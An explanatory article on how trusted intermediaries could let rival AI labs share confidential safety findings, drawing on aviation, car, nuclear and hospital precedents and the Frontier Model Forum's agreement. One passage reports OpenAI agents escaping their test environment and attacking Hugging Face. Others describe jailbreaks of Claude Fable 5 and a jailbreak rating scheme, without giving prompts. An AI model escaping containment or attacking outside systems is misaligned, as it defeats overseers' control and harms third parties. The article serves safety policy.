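# Trusted intermediaries for exchanging confidential AI safety information between rival labs

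## Why would rival AI labs need a go-between to share safety findings?

In AI safety, a trusted intermediary is an organization that receives confidential information from competing AI companies and shares only what they have agreed it can. These companies are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers and researchers, and to be first to release each new generation of models. They also build their models in broadly similar ways, so a fault that one lab finds may exist unnoticed in the others' products.

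In 2023, leading AI labs made voluntary commitments to the White House to work toward sharing information with one another on safety risks, "dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which graded the companies' conduct, counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Such information is awkward to share because a company would give it to a competitor only in confidence, if at all. Several bodies now offer to pass it on, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit formed in July 2023 whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

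A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. A trade secret is information, such as a lab's method for training its models, that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Antitrust law, also called competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, such as those to fix prices or limit output.

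### Four kinds of finding

The information a lab gives away by sharing a safety finding depends on whether the finding is a failure case, an evaluation result, a mitigation method or an incident report.

A failure case is an input and the bad output it drew from the model. Engineers at another lab can run the same input that afternoon, which makes it very useful to them and just as useful to an attacker. Besides exposing a weakness in the model, a raw transcript may show a rival what the lab trained on, because language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word.

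Evaluation results are the scores and observations from safety evaluations, such as how much a model would help someone trying to make a chemical weapon. They show more about a model's capabilities than about how to attack it. They can also reveal clues about release plans. A rival who learns that a lab has just run its full set of pre-release tests on a previously unknown model can make a fair guess at the launch date. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a legal study of cooperation between labs, notes that access to an unreleased model may let a competitor infer such market-sensitive information.

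A safety finding can also be a trade secret, especially when it concerns a mitigation method. These are ways to reduce a risk, such as a filter that blocks requests about nerve agents or extra training examples that teach a model to refuse them. The extra examples are part of the lab's training data, and a method that makes a model obey safety rules more reliably may also make it obey paying customers more reliably. Labs word their promises with this in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for telling governments about a dangerous model. Under the plan, the developer "may" share information including evaluation results and mitigation plans, subject to security measures and concerns about proprietary information. The paper describes this language as fairly vague.

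An incident report describes something that went wrong in use or in testing, and it often reveals information unrelated to its purpose. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own) escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model. Nobody could describe the event properly without disclosing that the model existed. Reports of near-misses reveal just as much, and often no law obliges a lab to make them. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), argues that voluntary channels suit near-misses better than formal reporting to an authority.

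### Publish, tell a rival, or stay silent

Suppose researchers at one lab find a kind of prompt that defeats their own model's safeguards, and suspect it would also defeat those of other labs' models.

Publishing the finding helps the most people. Every lab can then test for the flaw, including small ones outside any industry group, academics can check the claim, and the researchers get credit. But attackers can also use the finding, and users of every affected model are at risk until it is fixed. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes a warning from the Forum that greater transparency "can create information hazards in high-risk domains", and distinguishes transparency towards the public from detailed sharing with trusted actors. Publishing also draws attention to a weakness in the lab's own model or a competitor's.

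Google DeepMind's recent history gives some idea of how a company weighs those costs. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the change made it harder to publish work that could expose product weaknesses or reveal commercially valuable techniques. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on other firms' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. These accounts all rely on one newspaper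 report with unnamed sources, and DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing. If the report is right, though, the company had reasons to withhold flaws in a rival's product as well as in its own, which one would not expect if labs simply wanted their rivals to look bad.

A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's model can tell the rival directly, which keeps the flaw from attackers and lets the rival fix it. The finder gains goodwill, and perhaps a future favour, but shows a competitor where that competitor's model is weak. Other labs learn nothing, and connecting six labs in pairs would take fifteen separate arrangements, compared with six links to a common hub. Direct sharing also raises antitrust concerns. Felstead thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most safety collaborations, and US enforcers have been sceptical that labs need a special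 exemption, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. But Felstead also points out that uncertainty alone can deter a company. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve.

A rival may also use what it knows about a lab's weaknesses in ways the lab doesn't want. In June 2026 Amazon researchers said they had used specific prompts to get round some of the security restrictions on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Amazon competes with Anthropic and is also one of its major investors. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Sherwood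 News, reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive and government officials prompted the order. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Whether or not the order was justified, executives at other labs now have an example of the harm that can follow when another company knows about a weakness in a lab's model.

In the short run, a lab that finds a safety flaw does best by keeping quiet, because its engineers can patch its own model while competitors stay exposed. The competitors' users are exposed too, and have no way of knowing about the flaw. Each of the other labs must then repeat the same tests to find it, or learn of it after someone has been harmed. Felstead gives fewer repeated mistakes and less redundant work as reasons to share incidents and methods. A lab that keeps quiet may also lose staff. According to figures Nolan cites from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI hiring,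 DeepMind's share of the sector's research and senior engineering hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have contributed, though rivals' pay offers and low morale seem at least as good an explanation.

### The incentive problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early description of this trap in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper is about how much companies invest in safety, not what they tell each other. It describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it is in its own interest to defect. They argued that two things push AI companies to defect. Coming first may bring an advantage, so time spent on safety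 can put a company behind. And some of the harm falls on people who are not customers, much as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, so a company that does not pay for that harm spends too little on preventing it.

Their model carries over to the sharing of findings with little change. Let *p* be the probability, as one lab sees it, that the other will share in return. Let *a* be the value to the lab of mutual sharing, *b* the value of sharing and getting nothing back, *c* the value of receiving without giving, and *d* the value of mutual silence. Sharing is rational when

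*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = −2, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0, both labs prefer mutual sharing to mutual silence. But the left side of the condition is 5*p* − 2 and the right side is 4*p*, so the left side is smaller at every probability and both labs keep quiet. Now suppose that an intermediary passes findings only to labs that contribute, which cuts *c* to 1, and conceals who contributed, which raises *b*, the payoff from unreturned sharing, to −0.5. The condition becomes 3.5*p* − 0.5 > *p*, so a lab does better by sharing if it puts the chance of reciprocity above one in five.

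In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, the intermediary has lowered "exposure" (what a lab loses if nobody reciprocates) and "advantage" (what it gains by not reciprocating). Their other three factors are trust, the gains from mutual cooperation and the losses from mutual defection. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since cooperation comes in degrees, companies can defect without meaning to, and a lab may not know whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain. Checking on a rival is harder for findings than for safety budgets, because a lab can hardly tell what the rival has chosen not to mention. Other simplifications make cooperation look harder than it is. Labs deal with one another repeatedly, which gives them a reason to build trust, and the argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may not exist.

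### What a go-between does, and what it must be trusted with

The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. An intermediary can ease those fears by holding information, removing names, combining data and restricting how the information is used. Each of these tasks requires participants to trust the intermediary with something different.

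An intermediary that holds information receives a finding, keeps it safe and releases it only on agreed terms. Participants must trust its security above all, since a single archive of several labs' unpatched weaknesses would be an attractive target for thieves. They must also trust its judgement about what to share with whom. For government institutes that share with counterparts abroad, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes three tiers: information to share by default, information to assess case by case, and information that needs a relationship of high trust. A careless release could leak dangerous capabilities or damage relations with the companies that supplied the information.

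An intermediary can remove names so that a rival learns of a flaw without learning whose model has it. The intermediary still knows the source, so participants must trust it to be discreet, and they must also trust that removing names hides the source from the other labs. In a group of six, that may not be enough, because each recipient can rule itself out, leaving five candidates, and a detail about the model's size, tools or style of answer may identify the source. Removing such details protects the source, but engineers may need them to reproduce the flaw.

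An intermediary can combine several labs' results to find what no single lab could see. The labs must hand over raw results, or at least counts, and trust the intermediary to combine only comparable results, because what one lab calls a "failure" another may consider a mere oddity. Secure hardware and cryptography can reduce how much of the raw data anyone sees.

Restricting use means putting conditions on what a recipient may do with a finding. The Forum's agreement, for example, limits recipients to defined categories of safety and security work. Even with an intermediary, a lab that shares a finding must rely mostly on the other labs to keep to such conditions. A researcher who has read a competitor's training method cannot forget it at will, and both the intermediary and the lab that supplied the method would struggle to prove that it had shaped a commercial product.

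### Pooled trials: a worked example

Suppose that a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 trials on average, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. A lab that runs 10,000 trials has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so it would miss the problem more than a third of the time. If three labs each run 10,000 trials, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is about 95 per cent.

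In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the general version of this formula, in which each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. They observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If users' queries resembled the test queries, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries would happen 100,000 times a day in a model handling a billion queries daily.

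If anyone would recognise a failure at sight, the lab that sees it can tell the others, and nobody needs to pool anything. But a single odd output in 10,000 is easy to put down to chance, and engineers may well want a second case before they raise an alarm. The table gives the chance of one sighting and of two, first for a flaw that all three models share and then for flaws that they don't share.

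| Situation | Expected failures | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, 10,000 trials | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| Three labs, 30,000 trials, same flaw at the same rate in all three models | 3 | 95% | 80% |
| Three labs, 30,000 trials, rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and zero | 1.1 | 67% | 30% |
| Three labs, 30,000 trials, flaw in one model only | 1 | 63% | 26% |

Pooling therefore helps only when the models' flaws have a common cause, such as overlapping training text, similar training methods or shared software. If only one model has the flaw, the other labs' 20,000 trials add nothing. Common causes seem plausible. Anthropic said that the technique used against Fable 5 could also affect other major models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though the company had a strong incentive to say so.

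A single flat failure rate is also a simplification. Jones and colleagues find that risk often concentrates in the few queries most likely to draw out the behaviour, and in that case sharing the query itself is far more useful than sharing a count. They also show that a lab can do a good deal alone by extrapolating from its own tests. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. But the method needs a defined behaviour to measure, so it helps little with failures that nobody at the lab has thought to look for.

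Whoever combines the data can check for a common cause by looking at whether the failures are spread across the labs or concentrated in one. Three failures are weak evidence, though. Even if all three models shared a flaw equally, chance alone would put all three failures in the same lab's trials one time in nine. More trials would help, but only if the intermediary keeps a record of which lab each result came from until it has finished the analysis.

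## How have go-betweens worked in aviation, car safety, nuclear power and medicine?

Airlines, car makers, nuclear plant operators and hospitals faced a version of this problem before AI labs did, and the Frontier Model Forum points to aviation and nuclear energy as industries with lessons for AI. Four American go-betweens each rely mainly on a different form of protection. NASA removes names from reports by pilots and other aviation workers. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, combines car makers' data and publishes only the totals. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations restricts its reviews of power plants to a closed group, and patient safety organizations hold hospitals' error reports under a legal privilege.

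### Aviation: NASA's reporting system

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. United shared the lesson only inside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme, and in April 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened with NASA in charge of the reports. NASA cannot punish pilots, whereas the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA still funds the system, but NASA pays for its director, an arrangement that NASA (2017) says assures independence and confidentiality.

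Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports with NASA. Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA needs the reporter's name at first because an analyst may telephone to clarify something. The analysts then send the strip of the form with the name back to the reporter as proof of filing. They remove the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify the source, and NASA destroys the original. Under 20 per cent of reports go into the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.

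People who file reports get two kinds of legal protection. A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), forbids the FAA to use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA also waives the fine or suspension for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover anyone with another violation in the previous five years, or a case that shows a lack of competence. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can formally find that the person broke the rules.

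The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA forwards those reports, with names attached, to accident investigators or to the FAA and the Department of Justice. People deciding whether to report a near-miss therefore know in advance which reports will stay confidential. The waiver also gives people a selfish reason to report, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file for that reason.

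By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, that two sets of charts showed running in different directions. An FAA official replied that the charts should be correct by October. The totals don't show how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. Because people choose whether to report, analysts can't work out from the reports how common a hazard is. NASA describes the system as a way to pick up weak signals and generate hypotheses.

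### Cars: following one PARTS study

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) can show how often something happens, which ASRS can't. It began in 2018 with six manufacturers and now has eleven. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), helped set it up on the model of an aviation programme in which MITRE has worked with the FAA and the industry since 2007. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the government pays the whole cost, manufacturers may leave at any time, and decisions need a consensus in which the regulator has one vote, like everyone else.

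MITRE holds the data. All participants receive the pooled results, and each manufacturer also gets a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average. According to PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* (2025), the government sees only the pooled results, so the regulator cannot use the partnership to identify which manufacturer's brakes perform worst. The protection NHTSA and MITRE describe comes from limits on who can see the data, and they mention no special legal immunity for contributors.

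PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (January 2025) shows how this works in practice. Nine of the eleven manufacturers sent MITRE records of 98 million vehicles, covering 168 models. They listed each vehicle's build date, sale date and driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Manufacturers define these features differently, so MITRE worked with each one to fit the company's records to standard definitions.

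Police in 16 states supplied the other half of the data, reports of 21.2 million crashes. MITRE matched the two sets using each car's 17-digit identification number. It found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in a type of crash relevant to the features under study.

The analysts then had to allow for the fact that some cars are on the road more than others. They did so by counting how often cars were hit from behind, since a car's own emergency brake does little to stop another driver running into it. If *S* is the number of cars that struck the vehicle in front and *C* the number that were struck from behind, then

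effectiveness = 1 − (*S* / *C* for cars with the brake) ÷ (*S* / *C* for cars without it).

Suppose, with invented figures, that for every 100 times they were struck, cars with the brake struck another vehicle 50 times and cars without it 100 times. The brake would then be 50 per cent effective. In the real study the analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. They made a further correction for cars from model year 2020 onwards, because too few of these lacked the brake for a good comparison.

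PARTS found that cars with automatic emergency braking were the striking vehicle in 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023. A second PARTS analysis of the same vehicles, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), found reductions of 55.3 per cent in crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8 per cent in fatal or serious ones.

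PARTS left out some detail to protect the manufacturers. It reported on a class of vehicle, such as small cars, only if at least three manufacturers had models in it. For pedestrian braking, the analysts also merged model years into two groups instead of three, partly to follow the anonymity rules and partly because they had too few crashes. Other gaps came from the data. PARTS could not tell whether a driver had switched a feature off, or compare systems that use only a camera with those that add radar. The 49 per cent figure is the benefit of the brakes, and neither study estimates how much the partnership itself has improved them.

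### Nuclear power: reviews in a closed circle

After a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 more on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Utility executives sit on its board, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, meant to bring in other points of view.

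INPO sends teams to every plant, rather than waiting for reports, and judges each one against standards stricter than the legal minimum. In 1991, the visits came about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. INPO also studies unusual events at individual plants and sends a report to the whole industry when other plants could have the same problem.

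Confidentiality here depends on keeping the reports inside the industry, and GAO does not describe any step like NASA's removal of names. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) protects INPO's proprietary information under agreements that have no legal force. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's evaluation and check that the operator had told the NRC about any significant safety problem in it. But they could not keep a copy or use the evaluation as a basis for regulatory action.

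INPO has no legal authority over its members, and GAO describes its method as peer pressure. Insurance gives members a financial reason to heed its judgement. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) underwrites essentially all property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). NEIL is widely understood to consider INPO's ratings when setting premiums, but the ratings are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much they matter.

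GAO found that relying on INPO's private warnings limited what the public could learn. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, its staff decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO acknowledged that much of the information about such events was public anyway, because operators must report them to the NRC. Even so, nobody outside the industry learned that the regulator thought the fault might exist elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

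GAO found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. GAO was reviewing the regulator's independence, so it did not measure how much safer INPO has made the plants.

### Medicine: a privilege that was not enough

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created patient safety organizations (PSOs) to collect and analyse hospitals' reports of errors and near-misses. A PSO may belong to a hospital association or a private company. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality keeps the official list of PSOs and runs a network of databases meant to combine their data nationwide, with identities removed.

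On paper, the Act gives contributors the strongest protection of the four. Material a hospital prepares for a PSO is generally confidential and privileged, so a patient who sues the hospital cannot demand it as evidence. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other records that exist separately from the PSO. Disputes arise over which records are privileged, for instance when state law also requires the hospital to keep an incident report.

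HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of 600 hospitals, 79 per cent of which replied. More than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO), and many of those valued it. The national part of the scheme worked less well. Of 74 PSOs, 31 could not contribute to AHRQ's databases because they did not use the standard formats for describing an event.

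HHS OIG reviewed the programme again in 2025. Its report, *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, concluded that PSOs had helped some hospitals but that the programme "has fallen short" nationally. Twenty years after the Act, hospitals were still uncertain about the legal protection, and definitions of harm varied so widely that events were difficult to add together. Its earlier reviews found that 27 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and 25 per cent in 2018 (Medicare is the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65). These rates cover hospitals with and without a PSO, so they are weak evidence about the PSOs themselves, but they show no sign of the national improvement that Congress wanted.

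Part of the trouble is that a go-between such as a PSO can't pass on what its contributors never noticed. ADvancing States' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* summarises another of the inspector general's reports, which traced known cases of harm back to the hospitals and found the hospitals' own systems had missed half of them.

### How far do these precedents apply to AI?

The Forum has far fewer contributors than NASA's aviation reporting system. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and once analysts have removed the names of the pilot and the airline, thousands of people could have written any one of them. Removing names hides much less among the six companies that share through the Forum. Under a rule like the one in PARTS, which requires at least three contributors behind every published figure, six labs could be split into two groups at most.

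But nine manufacturers supplied the data for the PARTS study, and nine is not many more than six. I suspect the larger obstacle is getting data on outcomes. Police record car crashes independently of the manufacturers, and the identification number ties each crash to a particular vehicle and its equipment. AI has no equivalent of either. When a model gives someone dangerous help, often only the lab has a record of the conversation, so an intermediary would depend on the labs for data on outcomes as well as on their products. Labs would also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which the PSOs have not managed in two decades.

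A similar study of AI safeguards would also need a comparison group, and PARTS was already short of new cars without automatic emergency braking. Labs tend to apply a safeguard to a whole model at once, which leaves few users without it for comparison.

Speed matters more in AI too. The PARTS study published its results in January 2025, about 15 months after its crash data ended in September 2023. That delay is acceptable for cars that stay on the road for a decade or more, but a lab may have replaced its model by then. NASA's five-day screening is a better guide for handling jailbreaks and near-misses, even though it cannot measure how often they happen.

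The older schemes also had less commercial information to protect. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists for 2014–2023, more than half concerned airports, air traffic control or navigation, which no airline owns. Most American utilities were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could describe a plant's failings frankly without losing customers to another operator. AI labs compete directly and would be reporting flaws in the products they sell.

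A government also has little to offer AI labs in return for reports. The FAA's waiver appeals to pilots because the FAA can take away their licences, and INPO's members know that the NRC can shut down a plant. The United States does not license frontier models, so a lab that reports a near-miss has no comparable penalty to escape. A lab might still want protection from lawsuits or disclosure, like the protection US cybersecurity law gives to companies that share threat data. The experience of the PSOs suggests that such protection attracts contributors only as far as they trust it to hold up in court.

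INPO is probably the closest precedent for a small group whose members could identify one another even from anonymised reports, because it does not depend on anonymity. Its evaluators inspect plants in person, so they can also find failures that an operator has missed or would prefer not to mention. Copying it would mean letting outsiders into the labs and accepting the risk, raised by GAO, that warnings shared among members can displace warnings to the public. Proposals for an AI sharing centre face the same tradeoff.

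ASRS takes reports from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission, and this feature would carry over to AI more easily than its anonymity. The 1974 warning stayed inside United because the company was the only channel for it, but a pilot today can write to NASA directly. The Forum's agreement is between companies, so a finding reaches the other members only if the lab that made it decides to share it. An intermediary that accepted reports from lab employees could conceal who wrote them, even where everyone could guess the company, because a lab has far more employees than the industry has labs.

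## What does the Frontier Model Forum's agreement let its members share?

Under the Forum's agreement, member companies may tell each other in confidence about weaknesses in AI models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has described these terms in announcements, a policy brief and testimony to Congress, but it has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders can only partly trace how a finding passes from one lab to another.

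### From the mandate to the signing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023 with a mandate to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms for sharing information" among companies, governments and others concerned with AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the list in the Forum's *Publications*.

The Forum first tried out briefings on material from members' own publications, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This material included several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe malicious uses of its models. The Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. Because the companies were publishing this material anyway, the briefings tested whether the Forum could reach the right people at rival firms, but not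 whether a company would share a finding it wanted to keep from the public.

In the year before the agreement was signed, the Forum worked with its members' technical experts and lawyers to define what firms could share and to set up the legal protections they wanted. It announced on 28 March 2025 that every member had signed. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a "side agreement" in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole 2026). The phrase suggests that the agreement is separate from the terms of membership, which may make it easier to extend to companies outside the Forum.

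### Three categories and nine uses

Information qualifies for sharing only if it relates to one of three categories.

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data used to train a model.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. A lab could warn the others about a hacking group, its method of attack or the technical traces it leaves behind.
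- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. They include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

Failure cases fit easily under vulnerabilities, and the results of dangerous-capability tests fit under capabilities of concern. Mitigation methods have no separate category, although a filter that blocks a known jailbreak presumably "relates to" a vulnerability. An incident report would qualify to the extent that it revealed a vulnerability, threat or capability of concern.

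The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What it allows a recipient to do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats and build up knowledge of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Improve safety-specific development, for instance by generating artificial training examples that close a known safety gap |
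| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that supports responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |
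| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in the recipient's own systems |

The restriction depends on the purpose of the work, so it is hard to enforce when safety training also improves the product for paying customers. Uses with no safety purpose are easier to rule out. For example, none of the nine entries would allow a sales team to tell a bank about a competitor's unpatched jailbreak.

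### Why the Forum keeps the scope narrow

The Forum argues that a narrow agreement is more useful than a broad one because it brings together the teams building fixes for a particular risk. These teams keep taking part because they get information they can act on. In the Forum's view, a vague mandate can overwhelm recipients with material that lacks context or priority, while important findings reach no one because nobody is responsible for receiving them. The agreement is also meant for risks specific to frontier AI, which channels designed for AI in general handle badly.

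A narrow scope can also keep labs from sharing useful safety information. The Forum's announcement describes the aim as managing key risks to national security and public safety. A flaw that leads chatbots to give bad advice to people in distress seems to fall outside that aim, however many users it affects, although labs might learn as much from one another about that problem as about cyberattacks.

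The Forum's brief also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Suppose that researchers at a lab discover a jailbreak that makes their model write working malware. Warning other labs is information sharing, which is usually voluntary and continuous, runs in several directions and aims to prevent harm. If a criminal then uses the jailbreak to break into a hospital's network, the law may require the lab to notify a government authority. This is incident reporting, which follows a specific event, usually runs one way and gives the authority oversight. Incident response is the work that the lab's own technical, legal and security teams do meanwhile to cut off the criminal's access and repair the damage, with outside help if they need it.

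In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, the Frontier Model Forum says it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. This separation matters because, as the Forum points out, companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. If a two-way channel also served as a reporting system, companies might soon share only what the law required. The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident, and against thinking that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond.

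The Forum has published no equivalent of NASA's rule that reports of accidents and crimes go to the authorities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum or its other members would have to act if a "vulnerability" shared by one member described a serious attack that the authorities did not know about.

### Following a jailbreak from one lab to another

If a red team at a member lab finds a prompt that gets the lab's newest model to write attack code it should refuse to write, the lab may share the finding under the agreement but does not have to. The finding qualifies because the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability and names advanced cyber threats as a priority. The Forum has not made public who at a company approves the decision, or whether the company must decide by a deadline.

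An outside researcher could also find the jailbreak. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. These reports go only to Anthropic, and other labs receive them through the Forum only if Anthropic shares them.

Before sharing, the lab has to judge how serious the jailbreak is, and until recently companies had no common scale for doing so. In November 2026 the Forum released one in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four counts:

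- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do;
- capability scope, or how many kinds of attack it opens up;
- ease of deployment, or how little work it takes to use;
- ease of discovery, or how readily an attacker could find it.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the result to CVSS, the scale on which security teams rate ordinary software flaws.

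The four counts closely match those in a draft that Anthropic had published after it restored access to Fable 5. The draft adds up the four scores to rate a jailbreak from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak rates 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate 0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

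Anthropic's draft also gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. By that measure, a lab that warns its rivals privately keeps the danger lower than one that publishes, as long as nobody leaks the warning. The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors would score the same jailbreak similarly, but says it will test this. The test matters because disagreement over definitions kept patient safety organizations from combining their reports. For now the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum does not present it as part of the sharing agreement. Public comments close on 21 December 2026.

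Suppose the lab rates its jailbreak as serious and decides to share it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members may exchange "artifacts" as well as descriptions, and that they have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. The other labs can therefore receive the actual prompts. The update also describes a legal and technical infrastructure for secure, confidential exchange that protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law.

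The least is known about this middle stage. The Forum has not published whether its staff receive and store the prompts or only provide a secure link between companies. It is also unclear whether the staff remove the finder's name, or whether the finder can choose which members receive the jailbreak. These details determine how much a lab has to trust the Forum. If the staff only provide a link, the finder depends more on the recipient's discretion than on the Forum's security.

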